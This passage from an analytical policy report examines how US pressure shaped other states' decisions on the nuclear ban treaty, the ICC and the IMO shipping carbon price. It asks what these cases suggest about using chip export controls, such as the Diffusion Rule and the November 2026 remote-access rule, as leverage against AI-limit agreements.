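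Other objections concerned Sweden's partners. Lundin thought the ban on assistance was undefined and might cover cooperation that had only some connection to nuclear weapons. He examined joint exercises and staff work, the effect of seeming to criticise countries whose support Sweden sought, and Sweden's need for military help after it had cut its own forces. A cautious Swedish official could have raised all these points even if Mattis had never written to Sweden.

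Campaigners attacked the inquiry as one-sided and opaque. ICAN's *The Swedish TPNW inquiry* quotes scholars who complained that Lundin had, by his own account, talked to about 200 people but barely explained the reasons for their opinions. If the scholars are right, Lundin's report is a poor guide to how much American warnings mattered in those conversations.

On 12 July 2019 Wallström announced that Sweden would not sign the treaty for the time being and would seek observer status. She repeated Sweden's concerns about which weapons the treaty covered and how it related to the NPT. According to SpaceWar's *Sweden says not signing UN nuclear treaty* (2019), she added, "You also have to be a realist," but did not say what realism required.

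Swedish diplomats had voiced doubts about the ban weeks before Mattis wrote, so Sweden did not invent its objections to disguise a retreat. However, Wallström knew of those doubts in August 2017 and still hoped to sign. Between then and Sweden's refusal, the United States issued two warnings, and an inquiry had to assess defence cooperation after Washington had explained how it might react. Austria and Ireland, also EU members outside NATO, joined despite the same gaps in the text. They depended less on American military help, though Austria had more reason to accept the ban's faults because it had been a leading supporter. Mattis's letter probably strengthened the case against signing, but the evidence can't show that Sweden would have signed without it.

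Later events made the question of membership look more important. Sweden abstained on the annual UN resolution about the treaty until 2021, then voted no in 2022 after applying to join NATO, according to Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *Sweden*. It joined the alliance in March 2024 and now takes part in its nuclear planning. If Sweden had joined the ban in 2019, it could have withdrawn, but only by giving twelve months' notice and declaring that extraordinary events had put its supreme interests at risk. It would have remained bound if it was in an armed conflict when the notice ran out, which is a serious drawback for a country that would withdraw because it feared war.

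The Swedish government still cites the treaty's weaknesses as its reason for staying out. In 2023, then foreign minister Tobias Billström wrote to ICAN that the treaty had "several key shortcomings" and offered no credible path to disarmament. But Sweden was by then about to join NATO, which the treaty's supporters hoped to change, so his letter is little evidence of why Sweden decided to stay out in 2019.

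### The request to withdraw

In October 2020 the ban had 47 of the 50 ratifications it needed to take effect. The United States wrote to governments that had ratified it, telling them they had made "a strategic error" and should withdraw. It said that the other four original nuclear powers and America's NATO allies shared its opposition, according to an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, *U.S. urges countries to withdraw from U.N. treaty banning nuclear weapons*.

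No country is known to have withdrawn from the treaty. It reached 50 ratifications within days, and all 50 states were still parties at the end of 2025.

The request was weak coercion. The passages quoted by the Associated Press mention no penalty, whereas American pressure over the International Criminal Court put aid at stake. Most recipients had no nuclear guarantee to lose, and withdrawing would have meant publicly reversing a decision their parliaments or cabinets had recently approved. The episode suggests that a powerful state's disapproval will not break up a coalition by itself. It does not show what a threat to cut off something valuable would have done.

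### How far AI access resembles nuclear protection

What Sweden risked losing in 2017 resembles AI access more than a nuclear guarantee does. A guarantee is a promise about a war that may never happen, and it is hard to withdraw only part of it. A supplier can, however, delay an arms project or approve fewer chips. Small cuts like these are easier to carry out than abandoning an ally, so a threat to make them may be more believable. They also do less harm, which gives the target less reason to give in.

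American AI is easier to replace than American nuclear protection. An ally that lost American nuclear protection could look to France or Britain, whose arsenals are much smaller, or build its own weapons, which the NPT forbids. A country that lost American models could legally switch to somewhat weaker Chinese open-weight ones. In the decision rule, *a*, the share of the loss that a state can replace, is close to zero for nuclear protection and much higher for many uses of AI, though it is lower for a country that needs many top-end chips.

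The loss of AI access would also be felt sooner than the loss of a nuclear guarantee. A cloud company or model developer can close an account within a day, and a hospital that used it would notice at once, though a halt to chip exports works more slowly. The end of a nuclear guarantee might do no visible damage for decades, but in a war the country could lose its independence. Companies and voters would therefore complain sooner about an AI cut-off, although the worst possible loss is smaller for most countries. The difference between the worst possible losses will shrink if AI becomes central to air defence or intelligence.

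The nuclear ban directly restricts cooperation between allies, which current AI agreements do not. The Paris Call, for example, does not stop a signatory from buying Nvidia chips or renting an American model, so the United States could not plausibly claim that signing it made cooperation legally impossible. The treaty that Scher and colleagues propose would be more like the nuclear ban, because its monitoring of chips would rule out secret military data centres. A supplier could then describe a penalty for joining as the unavoidable result of the treaty.

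American allies also disagree with Washington more about AI rules than about deterrence. Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway all rely on American nuclear protection and stay out of the nuclear ban. Yet all four signed the Paris Call without the United States, as did Japan, and Germany and Australia signed the September appeal. Signing required little of them, but it shows that they do not follow Washington on every agreement about dangerous technology.

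The best argument for comparing the nuclear ban with an AI treaty starts with Sweden, a rich country with a long record of work on disarmament. It had voted for the treaty text, and its foreign minister wanted to sign. The United States warned that signing could harm ordinary forms of cooperation. Sweden stayed out, and the United States never had to carry out a penalty. An AI supplier could send a similar warning to whichever ministry depends most on its technology, and few people outside that ministry might ever learn of it. The United States also supplies both nuclear protection and AI to many of the same countries. A government that angered Washington over an AI treaty might fear for its defence as well as its chips, even if American officials mentioned neither.

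However, the states under nuclear protection had strong reasons to stay out before anyone threatened them. They believed that nuclear weapons kept them safe, and the treaty would have required them to change how they planned their defence. Several allies with no explicit nuclear guarantee to give up joined anyway. This argument is the more persuasive one for agreements like the Paris Call, because a supplier would have to rely on threats alone against governments that mostly favour the agreement. It is much less reassuring about a binding treaty on military AI or secret data centres. Such a treaty could conflict with existing defence commitments, and some governments that signed the Paris Call might side with Washington.

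## Aid cuts and economic threats over other international agreements

Sweden had to consider its defence when it decided whether to join the nuclear ban. In two other disputes over international agreements, the United States mainly threatened governments with the loss of money or trade. It cut military aid to members of the International Criminal Court in 2003, and in 2025 it threatened tariffs and sanctions against countries that supported a carbon price on shipping. These threats are more similar to restricting access to chips, computing power and AI models than the loss of a nuclear guarantee is.

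### The law against members of the criminal court

The International Criminal Court in The Hague tries people for genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity when their own countries cannot or will not. Its founding treaty, the Rome Statute, took effect in July 2002. The United States never joined, but the court can still investigate Americans, including soldiers and officials, for acts on a member's territory.

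Congress responded in August 2002 with the American Servicemembers' Protection Act. From 1 July 2003 it banned military aid to any member of the court, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Policy Regarding the International Criminal Court (ICC)*. NATO members and other major allies, such as Japan, were exempt. The president could waive the ban for any other country if he judged that aid served the national interest, or if the country signed an agreement not to surrender Americans to the court. Late in 2004 Congress extended the ban to some economic aid through the Nethercutt Amendment.

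Under the Act, a member could keep its aid and stay in the court if it signed the agreement, which was a much smaller step than withdrawing. The law also specified the penalty, the deadline and how to avoid the penalty, so governments knew in advance what they would get for complying.

### Who signed and who refused

The United States cut off military aid to 35 countries in July 2003, including several in eastern Europe, according to Statewatch's *USA deliberately undermining the International Criminal Court*. By late 2003, 70 states had signed agreements, including 50 of the 90 states that Statewatch counted as supporters of the court. Angola became the 100th state to sign in May 2005. By July 2005, 45 governments had publicly refused to sign, according to *The Power of the Weak State* (Cotton 2005), a master's thesis on the African responses.

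These totals overstate the campaign's success, because many signatories did not belong to the court and so were not subject to the aid ban. Of the 47 African countries in Cotton's table, which excludes North Africa, 32 had signed, but 13 were not members. Among the region's 27 members, 19 signed and eight refused: Benin, Kenya, Lesotho, Mali, Namibia, Niger, South Africa and Tanzania. That is still a high success rate for a request that many members thought would damage the court.

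Latin American and Caribbean members resisted more. By March 2007, 10 of the 22 had signed, according to the country table in the Congressional Research Service's *Article 98 Agreements and Sanctions on U.S. Foreign Aid to Latin America* (2007). Twelve members were subject to aid cuts, including Bolivia, which had signed an agreement but not ratified it.

The military aid at stake was small. In the 2003 fiscal year the twelve countries together received about $4.65 million for military training, which paid for 771 officers and officials to study in the United States. The economic aid was larger, at least $42.6 million in 2004, including about $11.4 million for Mexico. Mexico nevertheless joined the court in October 2005, and a government spokesman said it would support the court "whatever the cost".

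The cuts also hurt the United States. General Bantz Craddock, who commanded American forces in the region, told senators in March 2006 that the loss of training was preventing long-term relationships with future Latin American leaders. Some in Congress worried that China would gain influence. Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice said that penalising important military partners might be like "shooting ourselves in the foot".

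President George W. Bush waived the restrictions on military training for 21 countries in October 2006 and those on economic aid for 14 in November. During his presidency he issued nearly 90 waivers for countries that had not signed an agreement. In its defence act for 2008, Congress repealed the ban on military aid. But the *American Servicemembers Protection Act of 2002* still lets the president use "all means necessary and appropriate" to free Americans detained by the International Criminal Court.

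The aid cuts won exemptions for Americans from many governments, but the court kept gaining members. It had 104 in March 2007 and 125 in July 2026, according to *Rubio Vows to Dismantle the ICC Brick by Brick* (2026).

### Why some governments gave in

The American requests gave researchers an unusual chance to study whether treaties change what governments do. States that join a treaty may simply be those that already wanted to behave as it requires, so their compliance does not show that the treaty constrains them. The requests, however, gave members of the court a new reason to depart from their commitment after they had made it.

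Kelley (2007), in *Who Keeps International Commitments and Why?*, examined why some states signed agreements with the United States not to surrender Americans to the International Criminal Court, while others refused. American power and the threat to military aid explain some of the signatures. But many governments that refused stressed the court's moral value, and states with a strong rule of law at home stressed the importance of keeping their commitment to it. Kelley concludes that moral beliefs partly shape what states want, and that treaties constrain their members.

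A government that refuses a powerful partner has reason to cite principle whatever its real motive, so its public explanations are imperfect evidence of why it refused. However, if the legal argument were only an excuse, governments with weak courts could have used it just as easily.

Nooruddin and Payton (2010), in *Dynamics of influence in international politics*, used the same episode to avoid a common problem in sanctions research. A government usually chooses whom to threaten, and it may pick targets that it expects to give in. Some targets also comply before any sanction is imposed, which leaves researchers with too many stubborn cases. Here the United States had asked every country for the same thing, so Nooruddin and Payton could record who signed, how quickly, and whether the United States carried out its threat.

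The study tested several explanations, including shared interests, economic and security dependence, and domestic politics. Relative power and dependence on the United States helped explain governments' decisions, while alliances and security ties seemed to matter less. The weak result for alliances may be partly due to the law, which exempted NATO members and other major allies from the aid cuts and so gave them less reason to sign. Even so, the study suggests that a country's dependence on a supplier may predict its response better than an alliance with that supplier does.

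Other institutions helped governments to resist. The chairman of a Senate Foreign Relations Committee (2006) hearing noted that the European Union had cautioned countries hoping to join it against signing. Those countries had to weigh American military aid against the much larger benefits of membership. Some governments elsewhere signed but could not get their legislatures to ratify. Cotton similarly concludes that the African countries that refused drew on institutions at home and abroad.

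### The 2026 campaign to dismantle the court

The United States is now asking much more of the International Criminal Court's members. On 13 July 2026 Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced a campaign to dismantle the court. *United States Seeks to Dismantle the International Criminal Court* (Dominguez, 2026) reports that American diplomats will urge governments to withdraw and that the State Department plans visa bans and wider sanctions. The administration had already sanctioned the court's chief prosecutor and eight of its judges. *What's Driving the Trump Administration's Push to Dismantle the ICC?* (Patrick, 2026) reports that countries that continue to cooperate with the court may lose American aid.

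In 2003 a government could satisfy Washington by signing an exemption. To do so now, it must leave the court or at least stop cooperating with it, which would publicly reverse its own policy. The EU immediately rejected Washington's campaign against the court and called threats against the court or those who cooperate with it "simply not acceptable". Patrick thinks the campaign will probably be futile. Keith and Moraitou-Politzi (2026) argue in *Other Countries Should Not Help Rubio Dismantle the ICC* that Washington's request for support gives other governments a chance to push back.

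The European response is weak evidence of how poorer members will behave, since most EU countries have no American aid to lose. Poorer members may also find the threat less persuasive than they would have a few years ago, because the United States cut much of its foreign aid in 2025 for unrelated reasons. Many governments now have less aid to lose and less confidence that complying would protect it.

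It is too early to judge the effect on membership. Withdrawal from the Rome Statute takes a year, so a government that gave notice on the day of Rubio's announcement would remain a member until July 2027.

### The carbon price on shipping

The International Maritime Organization (IMO) is the UN agency that regulates shipping, which produces about 3% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions. Its proposed Net-Zero Framework would set gradually stricter limits on ships' emissions per unit of energy used. Ships that exceeded the limits would have to pay, and the cleanest ships could earn credits to sell. The payments might raise up to $15 billion a year from 2030, partly to help developing countries switch to cleaner shipping.

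In April 2025 governments approved the draft by 63 votes to 16, according to Schuler's *IMO Delays Vote on Global Shipping Carbon Tax by One Year* (2025). The supporters included China, India, Brazil, Japan and the EU's members, and the opponents were oil-producing states. The IMO planned to adopt the framework formally that October.

Before and during the October meeting, the Trump administration threatened tariffs and sanctions against countries that supported the framework, especially developing countries. A week before the vote, the American secretaries of state, energy and transportation also said the United States might restrict visas for ships' crews, charge extra port fees to ships linked to supporting countries, and sanction officials who promoted the framework. The administration objected that the framework would tax American consumers. As with the criminal court, the United States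 opposed an agreement that it expected to affect Americans even if their government did not approve it.

On 17 October, governments voted by 57 to 49 to postpone the decision for a year, with 21 abstentions. Singapore had proposed the delay and Saudi Arabia called for the vote. Rubio and the American ambassador to the UN, Mike Waltz, described the result as a "HUGE win" for President Trump.

### Why the two votes are hard to compare

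The April and October votes were on different questions, so the difference of 14 between them does not show how many supporters the framework lost because of American threats. In April governments decided whether to approve a draft, and in October whether to put off its adoption. A government could favour the framework and still want more time to negotiate. Schuler reported that some delegates hoped a pause would help countries to reach a consensus.

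The two votes also involved different groups of states, with 79 voting yes or no in April and 106 in October. The totals show that at least 14 of the April supporters did not vote against the delay, but not whether they voted for it, abstained or were absent. The number is higher if some of the 49 votes against the delay came from states that had not supported the draft in April.

That probably happened. Several Pacific island states abstained in April because they wanted a flat levy on shipping emissions and thought the framework was too weak. In October, Vanuatu's climate minister, Ralph Regenvanu, said his country had come to London "in reluctant support" of the framework. American threats cannot explain this shift toward support.

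Commercial interests may explain other changes. Greece and Cyprus, which have large merchant fleets, abstained in October even though the EU had supported the draft in April. Their shipowners' objections could explain this just as well as American pressure. The oil producers that voted no in April had their own reasons to want a delay and did not need to be threatened.

The threats may still have decided the outcome. The 57 votes for delay came from only 45% of the 127 states that voted or abstained. If five of those 57 had voted the other way, the motion would have failed by 52 to 54. The United States could therefore have secured the delay by changing a few votes or persuading enough governments to abstain, without frightening most of the framework's supporters.

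### The second deferral

The delay in adopting the IMO's decarbonization plan lasted longer than a year. On 4 December 2026, another two weeks of talks ended with a three-page outline and no agreed legal text, according to The Maritime Executive's *IMO Defers Decarbonization Adoption With More Discussions Set for 2027* (2026). Laura DiBella, the head of the US Federal Maritime Commission, had reportedly threatened sanctions on ships and cargo from states that backed the plan. Some countries with large shipping registers also opposed it.

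This time governments did not vote on the framework. The IMO's secretary-general said that members wanted a compromise and that forcing a decision could make the rules harder to put into practice, according to *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty* (Gao, 2026). He also mentioned changes of government, new policy priorities and unexpected conflicts. American pressure was therefore only one of several reasons for the second deferral.

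Governments will next meet in April 2027, to discuss a new text instead of the framework they approved in 2025. The rules would take effect in 2029 at the earliest, two years later than planned. The new text is also weaker in some respects, according to Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026). For example, shipping companies that miss their targets could invest in cleaner shipping projects, and perhaps profit from them, instead of paying into a common fund.

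Opponents have delayed the original framework, but Carbon Brief reports that most parties still support it, including the EU, China, Brazil and small island states. Tuvalu has said it may "bring the fight elsewhere", for example to the International Court of Justice.

### When material pressure works

Pressure seems to work best before an agreement is final. A government that voted to postpone the shipping framework broke no treaty and could still say that it supported the goal. In 2020 the United States asked states that had already ratified the nuclear ban to leave it, and the request failed. But early pressure can fail too. Mexico joined the criminal court more than two years after the aid cuts began, knowing that it could lose aid.

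Most AI agreements are still at an early stage, so a supplier state could delay them by pressing governments to support another round of consultations. Those governments would not have to renounce AI limits in public, and it would be hard to tell which of them had acted out of fear for their chip supply. This would be easier under rules that let a few states delay everyone else than under rules that bring an agreement into force among willing states.

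Nooruddin and Payton's findings suggest that what a country stands to lose also matters. Many Latin American governments could manage without a few million dollars of military training, but port fees or tariffs could do much more damage to a country that depends on shipping or on exports to the United States. Losing cloud services or frontier models might be worse still for some governments. Yet exposed countries do not always give in, and several small island states continued to support the shipping framework despite American threats.

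A large group can protect its members because a state that punishes them all also harms itself. The United States had to grant waivers partly because it had cut its own ties with so many armed forces at once. Numbers do not help when one vote can delay an agreement for everybody. The shipping framework had 63 supporters in April, but its opponents needed only a narrow majority on one motion to delay it. At the criminal court, each government decided for itself, and those that gave in did not take the others out of the court.

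Governments had another reason to hold out when they had domestic commitments to uphold. Legislatures sometimes refused to ratify agreements that ministers had signed under pressure, and Kelley's study suggests that states with a strong rule of law took their existing obligations seriously. An AI agreement that a parliament has approved and written into national law would probably be harder to abandon than a declaration such as the Paris Call, which a later government could quietly ignore.

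The size of the demand also matters. The United States had the most success in pressing members of the International Criminal Court when it asked them for an exemption, which they could grant without leaving the court. A state that supplies AI could similarly let a country join a coalition on condition that the country exempted the supplier's companies from the coalition's rules. Many governments might find that easier to accept than staying out. But if enough of them agreed, the coalition could keep all its members and still have little control over the companies that build most frontier models.

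## Chip export licences and country tiers

The American government can restrict a country's supply of AI chips under existing law, whereas Congress had to pass a new Act before the United States could cut military aid to members of the International Criminal Court. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department decides which advanced goods require an *export licence*, which is government permission to send a controlled item to a foreign buyer or give the buyer access to it. No published American rule makes membership of an AI agreement a reason to refuse a licence. But since January 2025, two administrations have sorted countries into groups and changed what each group may buy, sometimes within days.

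### How a chip sale comes to need a licence

If a Brazilian company orders 2,000 of Nvidia's most powerful processors, the sale needs permission from the US government, even if the chips are made in Taiwan and never enter the United States.

The 2018 Act allows export controls, including on chips, for national security or where they would significantly further American foreign policy. The government often invokes the foreign policy ground. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control office, relied on both grounds in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) and again in November 2026. The phrase "foreign policy" does not obviously exclude a dispute over an AI treaty.

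The Act does set some standards, such as requiring the bureau's rules to be transparent, predictable and timely. But the bureau can change those rules without asking for public comment first. Johnson reports that the bureau cited the Act when it did this in November 2026. The Act also exempts most export control decisions from the usual lawsuits against federal agencies, so a foreign buyer would have little chance of overturning a refusal in court.

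The next step is to find the goods on the bureau's control list. Entry 3A090 covers the most powerful chips, and entry 4A090 covers computers that contain them. The main measure is *total processing performance* (TPP), which is roughly the number of operations a chip can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, a leading chip in 2023, performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is a little under 16,000. Newer chips have a higher TPP, so a quantity limit set in TPP allows fewer of them.

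American law reaches the Taiwanese factory through the *foreign direct product rule*. Such rules have two parts, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2024). The first describes the product, such as a chip that a factory made with American software or equipment. The second describes where the product is going, who will use it or what for. If a foreign-made chip fits both parts, American export law applies to it. For advanced chips the second part covers the whole world, and the bureau kept it that way in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Most sales still don't need a licence, but the American government could require one for a new country without first extending its legal reach.

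Whether a sale needs a licence depends on the destination, the buyer and the intended use. Brazil has been a restricted destination since 19 November 2026. A company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, or in another country under an American arms embargo, needs a licence wherever it takes delivery. The bureau introduced this requirement in 2023 and has since confirmed it in guidance, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items*. If officials wrote a similar rule for companies from coalition members, those companies could not avoid it by building abroad.

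The Commerce Department issues export licences, and the Departments of State, Defense and Energy can review the applications. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security usually announces in advance whether it will presume approval, presume refusal or judge each case separately for a given class of applications. Case-by-case review gives officials the most discretion, because they can add conditions or take a long time to decide, and outsiders seldom learn why.

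A January 2026 change shows how officials can use this discretion. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved sales to China of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips from presumed refusal to case-by-case review. A month earlier, President Trump had announced that he would allow such sales to approved customers if the US government received 25% of the revenue. To collect the money, the administration put a 25% tariff on chips that enter the United States before going to foreign buyers. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* concludes that the easier review appears to depend on this tariff. Since a payment does not keep chips out of Chinese military laboratories, the administration was evidently willing to attach a condition unrelated to security, even on sales to its main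 rival.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, a week before Biden left office. It was the most systematic attempt so far to decide how many chips each country could have. The rule divided the world into three *country tiers*, and countries in the same tier faced the same export rules and quantity limits.

The top tier consisted of the United States and 18 partners, which could buy chips almost without restriction. CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 740* (2025), a copy of the regulation, lists ten EU members along with Australia, Britain, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea and Taiwan. The bottom tier contained Macau and more than twenty countries under an American arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. The middle tier contained all other countries, about 120.

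Each middle-tier country had a quota of 790 million TPP (total processing performance) for 2025 to 2027, equal to about 50,000 high-end chips, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would presume approval of licence applications until a country had used up its quota, and then refuse them, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* explains. A company could import up to about 1,700 H100s a year without a licence.

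Companies could buy more chips if they qualified as trusted buyers, which required them to meet American security standards and report regularly. A cloud company based in the top tier could then build data centres across much of the world, but it could put no more than 7% of its AI computing power in any one middle-tier country and no more than 25% in the whole tier. American companies also had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States. A company from the middle tier could apply for a national version of this status and buy up to 320,000 chips over two years, according to TecEx's *AI Diffusion Export Controls*.

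The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) offered to double a country's chip quota if its government aligned its policies on export controls, clean energy and technology security with those of the United States. The White House said these arrangements would help build "shared values" on the development and use of AI. The Biden administration seems to have been thinking mainly of security, but a later administration could use the same phrase to ask governments to support limits on AI, or to promise not to join them.

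Hmaidi and Chang, in *US swings boldly to block China's AI progress*, argued that the rule forced middle-tier countries to choose sides, by either accepting the limits or helping Washington keep chips from China. In July 2025 the regulation's list of countries that had given the required assurances was still blank. The blank list is weak evidence of how attractive the offer was, because the bureau had stopped enforcing the rule by then.

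The Biden administration put Ireland and New Zealand in the top tier, although both belong to the treaty banning nuclear weapons, which Washington had urged other states to leave. It put Poland and Portugal, both members of NATO, in the middle tier. The administration thus did not use membership of a disarmament treaty it opposed to decide who could buy chips freely, though it might have treated membership of an AI treaty differently.

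### One country at three limits

Suppose companies in a middle-tier country want 80,000 H100s between 2025 and 2027. To keep the arithmetic simple, this example assumes that none of them is a trusted buyer and that all their orders count towards the quota.

The basic quota of 790 million TPP covers 50,000 chips at 15,800 TPP each. The companies need 80,000 chips, or 1.264 billion TPP, so the bureau would refuse licences for the other 30,000. If the government then signed an agreement with Washington, the quota would rise to 1.58 billion TPP, or 100,000 chips. The companies could buy all 80,000, with room for another 20,000.

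Now suppose that Washington will sign only if the country stays out of an AI-limit coalition. Doubling the quota would add 50,000 chips, but the country wants only 30,000 of them, so it would lose 30,000 by joining. A country that wanted only 45,000 chips in total would lose nothing, because the original quota already covers them. The size of the loss, *L* in the decision rule, depends on unmet demand, so the same condition would matter a lot to a country with a large data-centre industry and very little to most others.

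Trusted-buyer status could shrink the loss further, because a company from the country that qualified for the national version could buy the missing 30,000 chips under its own separate limit of 320,000. The government would then depend less on its agreement with Washington, although the company would still need American approval of its security. The third limit on American leverage was the top tier, where no quota applied. The Carnegie Endowment article of May 2025 criticised the rule for offering middle-tier governments no clear way to get there, and suggested telling them that a sufficiently attractive offer could earn promotion. This would have strengthened American leverage by giving countries more to gain from pleasing Washington.

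### Withdrawal and the turn to bilateral deals

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the Diffusion Rule. Shortly before that date, the bureau announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it later, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025).

Chip companies and partner governments had protested. India and Israel objected to being left out of the top tier, and the EU disliked the division of its single market into ten favoured members and 17 others. Hmaidi and Chang gave the example of a cloud company with customers in Austria, a middle-tier country, that might have put its data centre in Germany, where it would not have needed a permit. The tiers therefore created resentment even in countries whose quotas were too large to constrain them in the short run.

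The Trump administration turned to deals with individual governments. In May 2025 the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced plans for a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. In return for access to American technology, the Emirates promised to strengthen their protections against its diversion. They also made an economic commitment to build or finance data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as those in the Emirates.

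A bilateral deal can contain almost any condition, and governments need not publish all of it. The same Carnegie Endowment article recommended pressing the Gulf states to stop investing in Chinese AI and chip companies. A deal could also require a state to promise to stay out of an AI treaty. Nothing public suggests that the Emirates made such a promise, and they later signed the September 2026 appeal, though it set no binding limits.

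A draft replacement for the Diffusion Rule circulated in early 2026 but did not take effect. The old rule remained in the regulations, unenforced, for 18 months, and companies were unsure which parts still reflected the bureau's view of the law.

### The rule of 19 November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security filed the replacement regulation, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), on 16 November 2026 and put it into force three days later, with comments due by 19 January 2027. Its stated purpose is to stop companies from China and other arms-embargoed countries from using American computing power, especially to train advanced models that could support weapons programmes, spying or cyberattacks. The regulation uses the term "Super Intelligence" for AI, as a recent executive order requires.

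The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said he had never before seen a bureau rule that the bureau had not written (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). White House and Treasury officials can evidently take direct charge of chip policy.

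#### Remote access through foreign data centres

Chinese companies that could not buy the best American chips could still rent them. The US Bureau of Industry and Security advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that selling computing power over a network was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A data centre in Malaysia could therefore lawfully rent chips to a Chinese company even if shipping them to China required a licence.

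The new rule narrows that opening. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. At the Diffusion Rule's rate of 15,800 TPP per chip, the threshold is only about 760 H100s. Under the rule's text, the data centre can be anywhere because the restriction depends on the customer's home country, although Johnson described the restricted data centres as being in the embargoed countries.

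Several provisions make the control harder to avoid:

- Data centres that share work over a network count as one, so an operator cannot divide a large Chinese customer among several small sites.
- The control also applies if a data centre takes on such customers after the chips have arrived. Its owner or operator may then need a licence.
- Data centres that already served these customers above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions".
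- Suppliers must investigate who directly or indirectly owns or controls their customers.

Officials will judge applications case by case. Systems that recommend products in online shops or posts on social media are exempt because the bureau does not consider them the same kind of security threat. Morrison Foerster warns that the bureau makes contestable claims about the legality of some earlier arrangements, so companies may face disputes over services they thought were lawful when they sold them.

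#### Licences for five countries

The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries. The stated reason is a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion", meaning chips might be passed on to China or another restricted buyer. The Commerce Secretary can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser.

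Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt from the licence requirement in these five countries if the supplier files monthly reports. An American cloud company can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor needs one. Customers in Malaysia can still rent computing power, but more of it may come from American companies. That would increase American leverage, because a rented service is easier to cut off than chips already installed.

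#### Factories, model weights and penalties for governments

A factory that makes advanced processors to another company's design must presume that they are restricted data-centre chips unless it can show otherwise. The bureau has now removed some of the ways to show that a chip is not restricted when its designer is from a country that faces a licence requirement. A country that tried to replace Nvidia's products with its own designs could therefore face American controls again when it looked for a factory.

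The rule formally abolishes the Diffusion Rule, including its quotas and its control-list entry for model weights. Export law can still apply to models, as the June 2026 order to Anthropic showed. The bureau also restored older licence requirements for several groups of countries. Buyers in many Gulf and Central Asian countries need licences as well, under controls first introduced in 2023 to prevent diversion to China.

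The Commerce Department says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion of the rule. It may restrict imports from them, require new licences or lower their status in the export control system. It can also put companies and individuals on the Entity List, which restricts their access to American goods. This is an explicit threat to foreign governments over access to chips, but it applies to lax enforcement.

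### What the choice of countries suggests

Singapore became subject to the new licence requirement less than two months after it signed the September appeal for control of frontier models. Two other facts make it unlikely that the requirement was a punishment for signing.

Most signatories of the appeal, including Australia, Canada, Germany and Kenya, are not among the five countries, which suggests that the administration was not penalising states for signing. In May 2025, more than a year before the appeal was published, the Carnegie Endowment article reported that the administration already seemed ready to restrict Malaysia and Thailand as smuggling centres. Singapore's inclusion also has a plausible separate explanation, because American officials suspect Megaspeed, a company based there, of passing Nvidia chips to China.

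The export rule is better interpreted as aimed at China, with the five countries affected because of their position in the trade. In the decision rule, the new licences raise *q*, the chance of losing access even without joining, by about as much as they raise *p*, the chance of losing it after joining. The export rule therefore adds little leverage over membership for now, though it gives officials more opportunities to use such leverage later.

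Malaysia's reaction shows how a dependent country responds to a demand about security. The country has attracted nearly $100 billion in data-centre investment since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Two days after the bureau filed the rule, Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said data-centre operators should comply.

Malaysia's government became less accommodating after considering the details. Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim accepted the rule for American companies but rejected limits on investors from elsewhere, as The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026) reported on 1 December. The same day, The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026) reported that Johari had asked Washington for the names of companies importing Nvidia chips, saying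 his officials lacked the customer records they needed to enforce the rule.

Malaysia quickly accepted much of the demand, despite having had no say in it, but Anwar objected where the rule threatened other investment. His objection may hurt Malaysia, because the United States has promised consequences for countries that tolerate evasion, and Malaysia cannot easily prove its good faith without the records it has requested. The dispute is only a few weeks old, and neither government has yet had to show how far it will go.

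### The threat over digital taxes

The November rule concerns who might obtain chips. On 25 August 2025, President Trump threatened to restrict chip exports over digital taxes and regulations. This threat is the closest explicit link between chips and regulation.

No country is known to have faced chip restrictions over its digital tax after the threat. The January 2026 change eased sales to China, and the bureau cited the risk of diversion as its reason for the November rule. Britain kept its digital tax and is not among the five countries that now need licences. The November rule did not single out the EU either, although the European Commission had rejected the threat.

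Trump may never have intended to restrict the chips. He may also have found tariffs easier to use, since they bring in revenue, while lost chip sales hurt American companies. Because he set no deadline, he could leave the threat open without admitting that he had dropped it. The open threat still poses some risk to a government considering a new AI law, but less than it seemed to in August 2025.

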